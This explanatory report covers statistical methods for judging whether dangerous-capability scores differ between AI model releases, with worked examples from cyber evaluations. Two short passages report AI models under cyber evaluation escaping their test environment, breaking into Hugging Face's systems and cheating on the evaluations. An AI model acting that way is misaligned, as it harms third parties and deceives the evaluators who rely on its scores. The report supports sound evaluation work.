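# Statistical tests for changes in dangerous-capability scores between model releases

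## What does a count of solved problems measure?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or developing a biological weapon. The developer, or a government institute, gives the model a set of hard problems from the area in question and counts how many it solves. If a new release (a model version that a developer deploys or reports on) solves more of them than an earlier one did, that can be evidence that the model has become more dangerous. But the sets are often small, and the difference may be only two or three problems. Statistical tests help judge how strong the evidence from such a small difference is.

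*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. It also distinguishes evaluations of dangerous capabilities from alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. A model that behaves exactly as intended can still be dangerous, because it may help someone who means harm.

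### How a score leads to a decision

Developers repeat these evaluations because their own safety rules require them to know when a model has changed. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes a common shortcut in which a developer infers that a new model is acceptable if it scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model already judged safe to release. A modestly higher score may need no deeper assessment if the new model is far from a level of concern, but near that level a small improvement on a test could correspond to meaningful progress towards a dangerous capability.

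Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the procedure in more detail. Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and assesses a new frontier model against them before its first external deployment. For later versions, Google first checks whether the model has meaningful new capabilities or has materially improved since the last version it assessed. If so, and if the gain could undermine the reasons for regarding the risk as acceptable, Google carries out another full assessment. Google's own procedure therefore includes a comparison between releases. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publishes evaluation results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards.

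In a framework of this kind, an alert threshold is the score that triggers a closer risk assessment. Google sets its alert thresholds below the critical level, so that a warning comes before a model could cross that level between two assessments. It may base the thresholds on expert judgement and other information as well as on scores. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how near the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan. Most such plans consist of safeguards, but if the model still seems far from the critical level and the risk seems acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Reaching the threshold does not in itself show that a model is dangerous, but if the threshold is 8 problems out of 12, a single problem can determine whether the closer assessment is required.

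### Why the sets are small

A larger set would make that single problem matter less, but good problems are hard to write. Someone who knows the field has to work out which obstacles an attacker would need to overcome to cause serious harm, then turn one into a task that is safe to run and possible to grade. The task also has to be the right difficulty. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes, warns that tests that are too easy or too hard are useless for comparing models. As models improve, problems that once distinguished them no longer do, and developers have to write harder ones.

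Running the problems also takes money and staff time. The same guidance advises evaluators to choose the number of problems and the number of repeated trials together, within their budget, so running more trials per problem means using fewer problems.

A model that met the problems in its training data may score higher than it would on unseen ones, and keeping questions or answers private reduces that risk. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took this approach in a programme it announced in July 2026, which tests models on datasets that their developers cannot see. Publishing problems about weapons or hacking could also teach something to people who would misuse it. Both risks make it harder to publish the problem set and let outsiders add to it, as ordinary benchmarks do.

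### From attempts to one unit of the score

Suppose one problem in a set of 12 is a hacking challenge. The model gets a command line on a small simulated network and must read a secret string from a server it has no permission to open. A script compares the model's answer with the string. Each run of the model on the problem is an attempt, and the evaluators allow ten attempts, each starting afresh. Only the fourth and ninth attempts succeed.

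The evaluators need a rule, called the pass threshold, to turn the ten results into one verdict. Here the threshold is at least one success, so a problem with two successes counts as solved and adds one to the score. With seven other problems solved, the release scores 8 out of 12.

The count leaves out much of the information in the attempts. A problem solved on all ten attempts would also have added one to the count, while a problem on which every attempt came within a step of finding the string would have added nothing. Under a stricter rule, such as at least five successes in ten, the same ten attempts would have counted as "not solved".

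The script also checks only the string, not how the model obtained it. CSIS recounts OpenAI's July 2026 report that models under cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment, broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. A count of solved problems measures skill at the problems only when the evaluators have ruled out such cheating.

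### Two sources of chance

Suppose the release has a 10% chance of solving the hacking challenge on each attempt. The probability that ten attempts all fail is about 35%, so the problem counts as solved about 65% of the time. If the evaluators ran two rounds of ten attempts with the same release, the rounds would disagree about this problem about 45% of the time, so a problem can move from unsolved to solved even when the model hasn't changed. (These figures, and those for the invented examples and coin tosses below, are this report's own calculations.)

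The choice of problems is also partly a matter of chance. A particular group of experts wrote the 12 in the set, and an equally competent group would have written others. To isolate this effect, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, each always giving the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. If each question drawn has an even chance of being one that a model gets right, the model's score varies between sets of 100 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5 questions. A gap of 2 is therefore not unusual, even though neither model ever changes its answer to a question. For a set of 12, the standard deviation is about 1.7 problems, or 14% of the set instead of 5%.

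Wang calls the variation between attempts "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". Repeating attempts reduces only prediction noise, while adding problems reduces both. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers questions whose difficulty is spread evenly, from those a model never gets right to those it always does, with each question scored as the average over its attempts. Going from one attempt per question to two cuts the variance of the total score (the square of its standard deviation) by a third. Four attempts cut it by half and six by five-ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Likewise, ten attempts at each of 12 problems are not 120 independent pieces of evidence about hacking in general, because the set contains only 12 problems.

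Even 12 may be too high. If four of the challenges depend on the same trick, a release that can do the trick gains four problems at once. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different details. Scores on sets of 100 problems varied from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. The effect was much weaker for software tasks grouped by the project they came from, so its size for a given set of hacking challenges depends on how alike the challenges are.

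### Three claims about a higher score

Suppose the earlier release solved 5 of the 12 problems and the new one solved 8. People who report this may mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

They may mean only that the new release did better on these runs. If the grading was right, this is true, because eight is more than five and neither source of chance can change that. But it can't be used to predict anything, even how the two releases would compare if the evaluators ran them again.

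They may mean that the new release has higher success rates on these 12 problems, so that it would succeed more often given very many attempts at each. A lucky round of attempts could produce the same gap, but the choice of problems doesn't matter because the claim is only about these 12. Wang compares this to a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the whole aim is to know the answers to that list. More attempts at the same problems can make the estimated difference in success rates as precise as anyone wants.

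Or they may mean that the new release is more capable at the wider class of tasks that the problems stand for, such as breaking into networks, in which case both sources of chance matter. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes the same distinction between performance on a benchmark's questions and performance on the broader set of similar questions. It compares 22 language models and finds that some pairs differ clearly on the benchmark's questions but not on the broader set, because the uncertainty about the broader set is larger.

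How much larger depends on which models are compared. Similar models tend to find the same questions hard, so when two of them answer the same questions, much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out of the difference between their scores. Wang finds that the remaining variation from the choice of questions is typically smaller than the variation between attempts. In one comparison of two training runs on 500 software tasks, it was about a sixth as large. Repeated attempts are therefore well worth making when the releases are closely related, even if the aim is to draw conclusions about the wider class.

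Safety decisions need the claim about the wider class, but that claim rests on an assumption that repeating the test cannot check. Miller's analysis assumes that the questions are a random draw from a much larger unseen collection. Experts instead write the hacking challenges that occur to them and that they can grade. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but that the tasks an attacker faces do not come from the set. It also argues that a success establishes a lower bound on what the model can do. One genuine success is enough for that, without any statistics. Showing that the new release can do more than the old one is harder, because a failure by the old one does not show that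 it lacked the ability.

### The vocabulary of testing, with a coin

The standard statistical terms are easiest to understand with a simple example. Someone tosses a coin ten times, gets nine heads, and wonders whether the coin is fair.

The null hypothesis is the default explanation that a test may reject. Here it is that the coin is fair, and in a comparison of releases it is usually that nothing has changed. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if the null hypothesis is true. A fair coin gives nine or ten heads in ten tosses about 1.1% of the time. This is the one-sided p-value for nine heads, which counts only results with at least that many heads. A two-sided test also counts results with at least nine tails, which doubles the figure to 2.1%. By convention, researchers often call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.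 Eight heads would not have been significant, with a two-sided p-value of 10.9%. The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, which would also depend on how common unfair coins are.

A one-sided test is legitimate for dangerous capabilities, where the concern is a rise in scores, if the evaluators commit to it before they see the results. Choosing the direction afterwards halves the p-value without any additional evidence. This report uses two-sided tests unless otherwise stated, because they remove the temptation to do this.

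A confidence interval gives the range of rates of heads that fit the data reasonably well, which is more useful than testing whether the coin is exactly fair. For nine heads in ten, an exact 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The 95% describes the method. If many people repeated the experiment and each calculated an interval, about 95% or more of the intervals should contain the true rate. The percentage that actually do is the method's coverage, and for some common methods it is well below the stated level. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars, which rely on a large-sample approximation called the central limit theorem, tend to be far too narrow on small specialised benchmarks. Coverage also falls when problems share a source and the method ignores it. In Qiu's set of 100 problems from 10 templates, nominal 95%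 intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Power is the probability that a test detects a change of a given size when the change is real. Suppose the coin has a large bias and lands heads 80% of the time. With ten tosses, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs at least nine heads (or at most one) to call the coin unfair, which happens in only 38% of experiments. The other 62% find no significant departure from fairness, so that result is weak evidence that the coin is fair. Twenty tosses raise the power to 80%, and fifty to 99%. Low power is a particular problem in safety testing because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra assessment.

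## What can a single count such as 0 of 13 show?

Before comparing two releases, it helps to know how much one count can establish about one release. Two counts serve as examples here, 0 of 13 problems solved and 11 of 12, both from Google's published cyber results for its Gemini models. The observed success rates are 0% and 91.7%. The true rate is the share of problems in the wider class that the release would solve under the same conditions and the same pass threshold. There are several ways to compute a confidence interval for it, and on sets this small the choice can matter. (The intervals and probabilities for these two counts, and for the invented examples below, are calculations made here and not Google's figures.)

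### Four ways to compute the interval

All four methods assume that the problems are independent and that the release has the same chance of solving each. The number of problems is n, the number solved is x, and the observed rate x/n is p̂. The number z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

The simplest method is the Wald interval:

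p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root is the standard error, an estimate of how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one. The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. The Wald interval is unreliable here because it estimates the standard error from the observed rate. When a release solves nothing, p̂ and the standard error are both zero, so the interval for 0 of 13 runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, 13 failures would prove that the release could never solve such a problem. The interval can also include impossible rates. For 11 of 12 it runs from 76% to 107%, and with 12 problems it extends below 0% or above 100% whenever the release solves one, two, ten or eleven of them.

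The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this by turning the calculation round. It takes each possible true rate p, works out the standard error that this rate would imply, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For 0 of 13 the condition is p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/13). Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ 3.84 × (1 − p)/13, so p can be at most 3.84/16.84, or 22.8%. The general formula is:

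(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The limits always stay between 0% and 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the exact probability of each possible count instead of the bell curve. For an observed count of x, the upper limit is the true rate at which a count of x or lower would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which a count of x or higher would occur only 2.5% of the time. A model scores 0 of 13 only by failing every problem, which has probability (1 − p)^13 if its true rate is p. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives an upper limit of 24.7%. The method guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate is. Because counts are whole numbers, its coverage is usually above 95%, and its intervals are wider than necessary on average.

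The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each true rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After x successes in n attempts, the updated probabilities follow a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution, and the 95% credible interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

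| Method | 0 of 13 | 11 of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 76.0% to 107.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 22.8% | 64.6% to 98.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 24.7% | 61.5% to 99.8% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 23.2% | 64.0% to 98.1% |

The Bayesian lower limit for 0 of 13 is slightly above zero only because the method cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end, so it isn't evidence that the release can solve anything. Apart from the Wald interval, the methods agree closely. A release that fails at all 13 problems might still be able to solve more than a fifth of the wider class of problems, and one that solves 11 of 12 might be able to solve fewer than two-thirds of it.

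### The dispute over large-sample error bars

Although the Wald interval fails badly here, evaluators still use it, and the case for doing so comes from larger tests. Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, was responding to the practice of printing the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be luck. He recommends printing a standard error beneath every score, calculated as the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. When every question scores 0 or 1, this gives almost exactly the Wald formula. It also works for partial credit and can be extended to questions that come in related groups. Miller sees little need for the common alternative, the bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results and records how much the average varies.

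This works well on a large test. Miller's fictional model scores 65.5% on 5,000 questions with a standard error of 0.7 points, so the interval extends only 1.4 points either way. But the argument requires a large number of questions. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of the paper for general readers, applies it to evaluations with hundreds or thousands of unrelated questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. His argument therefore doesn't support using the formula on 13 problems.

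Bowyer and colleagues accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they point out that researchers are moving towards smaller, more specialised sets, and that large benchmarks often consist of many small sub-tasks, each of which needs its own error bar. On a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, they show that Wald intervals have zero width for some models and extend past the possible range for others.

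They tested the methods in a simulation where the true success rates were known. They drew 100 rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size.

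Bowyer and colleagues recommend those two over Clopper-Pearson, which they regard as too cautious. They also describe the Clopper-Pearson interval as the Bayesian one with the uniform prior removed. For 0 of 13, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/13). The Bayesian limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/14), which is what Clopper-Pearson would give if the release had failed one more problem. The prior acts like a small amount of extra data, which narrows the interval.

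The simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior, which favours that method by guaranteeing that its average coverage is correct. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tested cases in which models tend to do very well or very badly. Bayesian coverage changed, but it generally stayed at or above the Wald method's. These cases matter for dangerous capabilities because the problems are hard and many releases have true rates near zero, where coverage can be poor even if the average over all possible rates is good.

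*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), which presents the evalstats software package, tests many interval methods on simulated pass-or-fail data with 12 fixed true rates, from 2% to 98%. With 15 questions, nominal 95% intervals from both the Wald method and the bootstrap contained the true rate about 69% of the time. Wilson intervals did so about 96% of the time and Clopper-Pearson intervals about 99%. When Arawjo instead drew samples of 15 questions from real benchmark results, Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate about 85% of the time, and Wilson intervals again did so 96% of the time.

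The simulated figures for the Wald method are so low because more than half of the 12 rates lie within 10 points of 0% or 100%. A release with a true rate of 2% solves none of 15 problems 74% of the time, and the Wald interval then has zero width and excludes the true rate.

Arawjo also reports each method's worst coverage for any combination of true rate and test size, which was 17% for Wald, 81% for a Bayesian interval, 91% for Wilson and 95% for Clopper-Pearson. So the preference for Wilson or Bayesian intervals rests on their average performance, while Clopper-Pearson does better in the worst case. For a claim that a release lacks a dangerous capability, the worst case seems the better standard. If the true rate were 22.8%, the Wilson upper limit, the release would score 0 of 13 about 3.5% of the time, more than the intended 2.5%. At the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, it would do so exactly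 2.5% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval is two percentage points wider, which is small compared with the uncertainty that remains after only 13 problems.

The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions, so it would report none for a count out of 12 or 13. Arawjo chose this minimum partly because errors become hard to control with so few questions. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds even for a single problem, although the interval is then too wide to be of much use.

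### How many failures would show that a capability is absent?

People who cite a score of 0 of 13 usually want to claim that the success rate is below some level. If a release has a true success rate p and the problems are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability equals 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 20.6% for 13 problems. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval has a higher upper limit, 24.7%, because it splits the 5% allowance for error between the two sides.

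Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The bound p satisfies n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 13 problems it gives 23%, a little too high because p isn't small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising the zero-success bound in medical statistics in 1983.

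The same equation gives the number of problems that a release must fail at, without a single success, before evaluators can exclude a given rate:

| True rate to exclude | Failures needed, with no success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many problems. Kaur gets the same figure, 299, for a rate of 1%. That is a modest number of harmful requests to send to a chatbot, the kind of test Kaur studies, but a very large number of hacking challenges for experts to write one by one.

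*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. Evaluators first choose a safety threshold, the success rate below which they would regard the capability as absent for practical purposes. The null hypothesis is that the true rate is at or above the threshold, and only a low enough count of successes can reject it. The release is therefore treated as capable until the results show otherwise, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

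With a threshold of 10%, the one-sided p-value for 0 of 13 is 0.9^13, or 25%. No other score on 13 problems gives a lower p-value, so the test has no power, and even a release with no hacking ability could not pass. With a threshold of 25%, the p-value for 0 of 13 is 2.4%, which is significant, but a single success would raise it to 13%. A release with a true success rate of 5% would therefore have only a 51% chance of passing, because it would have to fail all 13 problems.

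Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact power curves for such tests and apply their methods to published results. They find that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent were too small to support the policy claims based on them, because the evaluations had too little power at the thresholds those claims implied.

Reversing the burden of proof also changes which mistake low power makes more likely. In an ordinary test of whether an AI system helps people cause harm, the null hypothesis is that it gives no help, so a study with low power is more likely to miss a real danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends planning such studies for at least 95% power. In a test of absence, the 5% significance level limits the chance of clearing a dangerous release, and low power makes the test more likely to fail to clear a safe one. That mistake uses the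 developer's time and money but does not put the public at risk.

Evaluators can often use fewer problems by testing one at a time and stopping as soon as the results are clear enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do this with a standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, and report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the developer hopes to show that the success rate is nearer 1%. After each problem, the evaluators divide the probability of the results so far at a rate of 1% by their probability at 10%. Every failure multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and every success multiplies it by 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. They declare the capability absent if the ratio reaches 18 and give up the claim if it falls to about 0.1. These limits allow roughly a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a release whose true rate is 10%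 and at most about a 10% chance of failing to clear one whose true rate is 1%. A release that never succeeds reaches the upper limit after 31 problems, which is about a third fewer than the 46 needed by a fixed-length test with the same error rates, but still more than twice 13.

A result can be evidence about a rate without ruling it out. Kaur measures this evidence as the factor by which a result with no successes should change the odds between two possible rates. By that measure, 0 of 13 halves the odds that the true rate is 10% rather than 5%. It reduces the odds of 1% against 0.5% by only about 6%, because a release with either of these lower rates would probably fail all 13 problems.

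Kaur adds that a well-chosen test can make up for small numbers. Suppose a dangerous model would succeed at a test 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failure then reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the test were instead a list of requests that a dangerous model answers harmfully once in a thousand times, and an acceptable model half as often, it would take roughly 4,400 harmless responses to provide as much evidence. A few problems that capable attackers nearly always solve therefore provide more evidence than many that even they would usually fail, provided that the evaluators know how capable attackers perform.

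All of these bounds apply to the release as the evaluators ran it, with their tools, instructions and limit on attempts. Kaur makes the general point that such a rate describes the model, test procedure and scoring rule together. Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do because there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluators have drawn out its full ability. Better tools or additional training may let the same model succeed where it failed before, and they note that scores on some benchmarks have risen steadily with the underlying model unchanged. Testing more problems would not resolve this uncertainty. The bound of 20.6% for 0 of 13 holds for those test conditions, and extending it to an attacker with better tools requires separate evidence. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, thinks an argument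 from inability can be good enough for systems with low capabilities, but that confidence in it should fall as results approach the thresholds for concern.

### Why ten attempts at 13 problems are not 130 problems

Developers often give a model several attempts at each problem, but counting those attempts as separate trials to reach the numbers in the table above is a mistake if the claim is about hacking in general. For a release that fails all ten attempts at each of 13 problems, this would mean applying the zero-success formula to 130 trials, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% instead of 20.6%.

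A release that has mastered one technique might solve 10% of the problems in the wider class on every attempt and never solve the rest. There is a 25% chance that a set of 13 problems drawn from that class includes none it can solve. The release would then fail all 10 attempts at each problem, or 130 in total, and it would still fail every time with 100 attempts at each. A calculation that pools the 130 attempts as if they were independent, each with a 10% chance of success, would put the probability of 130 failures at about one in a million instead of 25%.

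At the opposite extreme, the release would have the same small chance of success on every attempt at every problem. A second attempt at an old problem would then be as informative as a first attempt at a new one, and the pooled bound would be correct. Real problem sets lie somewhere between these extremes, but 130 failures cannot show where, because they would look the same in both cases.

Miller warns against the pooled calculation for this reason and recommends averaging the attempts at each question first, so that each question contributes one number. The attempts at one question form a cluster, like several questions about the same passage in a reading test. In Miller's measurements on one such reading test, allowing for the clusters made the standard error about three times as large, as if the test had only a ninth as many questions. But his correction is calculated from differences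 between the observed scores, so when every score is zero, as in 0 of 13, the corrected standard error is zero too. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions and found that on small sets neither the plain nor the corrected formula gave the right coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian one that modeled the clusters did.

Repeated attempts do support a narrower claim. If the attempts are independent runs, 130 failures show with 95% confidence that the average success rate per attempt on these 13 problems is below 2.3%. This holds even if some problems are harder than others. The limit for any single problem is looser, since ten failures on it are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt.

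For the wider class of problems, the bound that holds without further assumptions stays at 20.6% however many attempts the evaluators make on these 13 problems. They would do better to write 16 more. If a release then failed on one attempt at each of the 29, they could exclude an average success rate of 10% per attempt across the class, with fewer than a quarter as many attempts.

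## How do exact tests compare two releases?

A comparison between releases involves two uncertain scores, and the right test depends on how the evaluators collected them. If they ran each release many times at a single task, the two sets of attempts are independent, and Fisher's exact test fits. If they gave both releases the same set of problems, every result for one release has a counterpart for the other, and the exact McNemar test fits. Both tests get their p-values by counting possible outcomes, so they work with any number of attempts or problems. (The p-values, error rates and intervals for particular counts below are calculations made here, not figures from the evaluators.)

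### Repeated attempts at one task

UK AISI has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which a model attacks in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

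The null hypothesis is that both versions have the same chance of finishing. If so, the 9 successes are equally likely to fall on any 9 of the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to choose 9 attempts from 20. There are 210 ways to choose 6 of the newer version's 10 attempts and 120 ways to choose 3 of the earlier version's 10, so the newer version has exactly 6 of the successes in 210 × 120 = 25,200 ways, or 15% of the total.

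In general, if the earlier release makes a attempts, the newer one makes b, and K attempts succeed altogether, the probability that the newer release has k of the successes is:

C(b, k) × C(a, K − k) / C(a + b, K)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. A p-value also includes more extreme results. Adding the ways the newer version could have 7, 8 or all 9 of the successes brings the count to 31,060, or 18.5%. Results at least as lopsided in the other direction are equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. If the two versions were equally good at the attack, a gap of at least three would still appear in more than a third of experiments with 9 total successes.

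The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the evaluators ran both versions in the same way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses earlier data from this network, describes the attempts as independent runs by a standard agent with common hacking tools. AISI allowed both versions up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and neither faced active defenders. But AISI does not state whether the software around the model stayed the same between the two tests, so even a very small p-value would not show whether a better model or better software produced the gap.

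AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives ten attempts per task as the institute's default. With ten attempts for each version, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the versions differ by at least five successes, and usually six. For example, an improvement from 0 to 5, from 1 to 7, or from 3 to 9 would be enough. Success rates of 30% and 60% would give a p-value of 0.11 with 20 attempts per version and 0.037 with 30.

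### Proof that a model can finish at all

Showing that a model can finish an attack takes far less evidence than showing that it succeeds more often than another model, because one success is enough. No model had finished this attack before Mythos Preview, which did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished none of its ten attempts at the full budget. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for this difference, so the counts are weak evidence that Mythos Preview has the higher success rate, but they do show that it can finish the attack. AISI accordingly says that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks to which it already has access.

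The success has to be genuine, though, and in July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For a claim based on one success, reading the record of that attempt is therefore more useful than any statistical test.

The ten failures by Opus 4.6 are much weaker evidence, since an exact 95% interval for its success rate extends up to 31%. "The first model to finish" describes only the attempts that AISI made, and an older model might also have finished with a few dozen more attempts.

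AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial site. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it, while the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. AISI doesn't say how many attempts the earlier version had. If it also had ten, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.21 for Cooling Tower alone. The test can also cover both networks together, by counting the successes on each separately and then adding up the newer version's share of them. This gives a p-value of 0.07, which is noticeably stronger evidence of an improvement than either network provides alone, but is still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

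Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out that confusion between these versions affected the public debate. People who thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been looking at results for the early version. AISI's counts fit this account, since GPT-5.5 and the early version each finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI calls the later version much stronger. That may well be right, but the difference between 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 is not enough evidence on its own.

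### The same problems for both releases

Most dangerous-capability evaluations contain many problems, and evaluators give both releases the same ones. Each problem has one of four outcomes: both releases solve it, neither does, only the newer one does (a gain), or only the earlier one does (a loss). Gains and losses are both called status changes.

The exact McNemar test uses only the status changes. If the releases are equally capable, each problem is as likely to be solved by only the newer one as by only the earlier one, however hard it is. Each status change is therefore a gain with probability 1/2. Problems that both releases solve, or that neither does, provide no evidence about which is better, because those outcomes would be just as likely if the releases were swapped.

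With m status changes, of which g went in the more common direction, the two-sided p-value is therefore the same as for g heads in m tosses of a fair coin:

2 × (C(m, g) + C(m, g + 1) + … + C(m, m)) / 2^m

When gains and losses are equal, the p-value is 1. For a split of 5–0, the probability of five heads in five fair coin tosses is 1/32, and doubling it to include five tails gives a p-value of 0.0625. For 6–0, the p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. A two-sided test needs at least six status changes to reach 0.05, because the most extreme result possible is every change going in the same direction. A one-sided test for a rise, chosen in advance, needs at least five.

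The formula doesn't include the total number of problems, so a 6–0 split gives a p-value of 0.031 whether the set has 12 problems or 1,200. A larger set helps only because more of its problems are likely to change status.

Losses weaken the evidence quickly. With one loss, seven gains are not enough for significance (p = 0.070), but eight are (p = 0.039). Because the exact p-value depends on the number of losses, it can't be calculated from two total scores. In the earlier example, one release solved 5 of 12 problems and the next solved 8. The split could be anything from three gains and no losses (p = 0.25) to seven gains and four losses (p = 0.55). For a given difference in score, the p-value is lowest when there are no losses, so two releases whose scores differ by fewer than six problems can never differ significantly on this test.

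### Why the exact test rarely raises a false alarm

A test at the 5% level should wrongly report a change in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. The exact McNemar test does so less often because status changes, like coin tosses, have only a few possible outcomes, so the false-alarm rate usually can't be set to exactly 5%. With eight status changes, rejecting the null hypothesis only for an 8–0 split gives a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. Rejecting it for a 7–1 split as well would raise the rate to 7.0%, which is over the limit, so the test rejects only for 8–0.

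| Status changes | Smallest majority that reaches 0.05 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0% |
| 6 | 6–0 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 7–0 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 8–0 | 0.8% |
| 9 | 8–1 | 3.9% |

The rate goes up and down as status changes are added, and it never reaches 5%. Statisticians call such a test conservative.

The number of status changes varies by chance, which lowers the overall false-alarm rate further. Suppose two equally capable releases attempt 12 problems and each problem has a 30% chance of changing status. Usually fewer than six problems change status, which is too few for the test to reject the null hypothesis. Overall, the test gives a false alarm in only 0.3% of comparisons.

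Fisher's test is also conservative. If two releases each make ten attempts at a task and both have a 50% chance of success on each attempt, about 1.3% of comparisons give a false positive. Being conservative also gives the test less power to detect real increases in dangerous capability.

### Why Fisher's test is wrong for shared problems

McNemar's test suits two releases that attempted the same problems, but developers often publish only total scores, so people may use Fisher's test instead. Its p-value can be higher or lower than McNemar's. Suppose an earlier release solved none of 12 problems and a newer one solved 5. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.037, below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Because the earlier release solved nothing, the newer release did better on all 5 problems where their results differ, and the exact McNemar test gives 0.0625, which is above the threshold.

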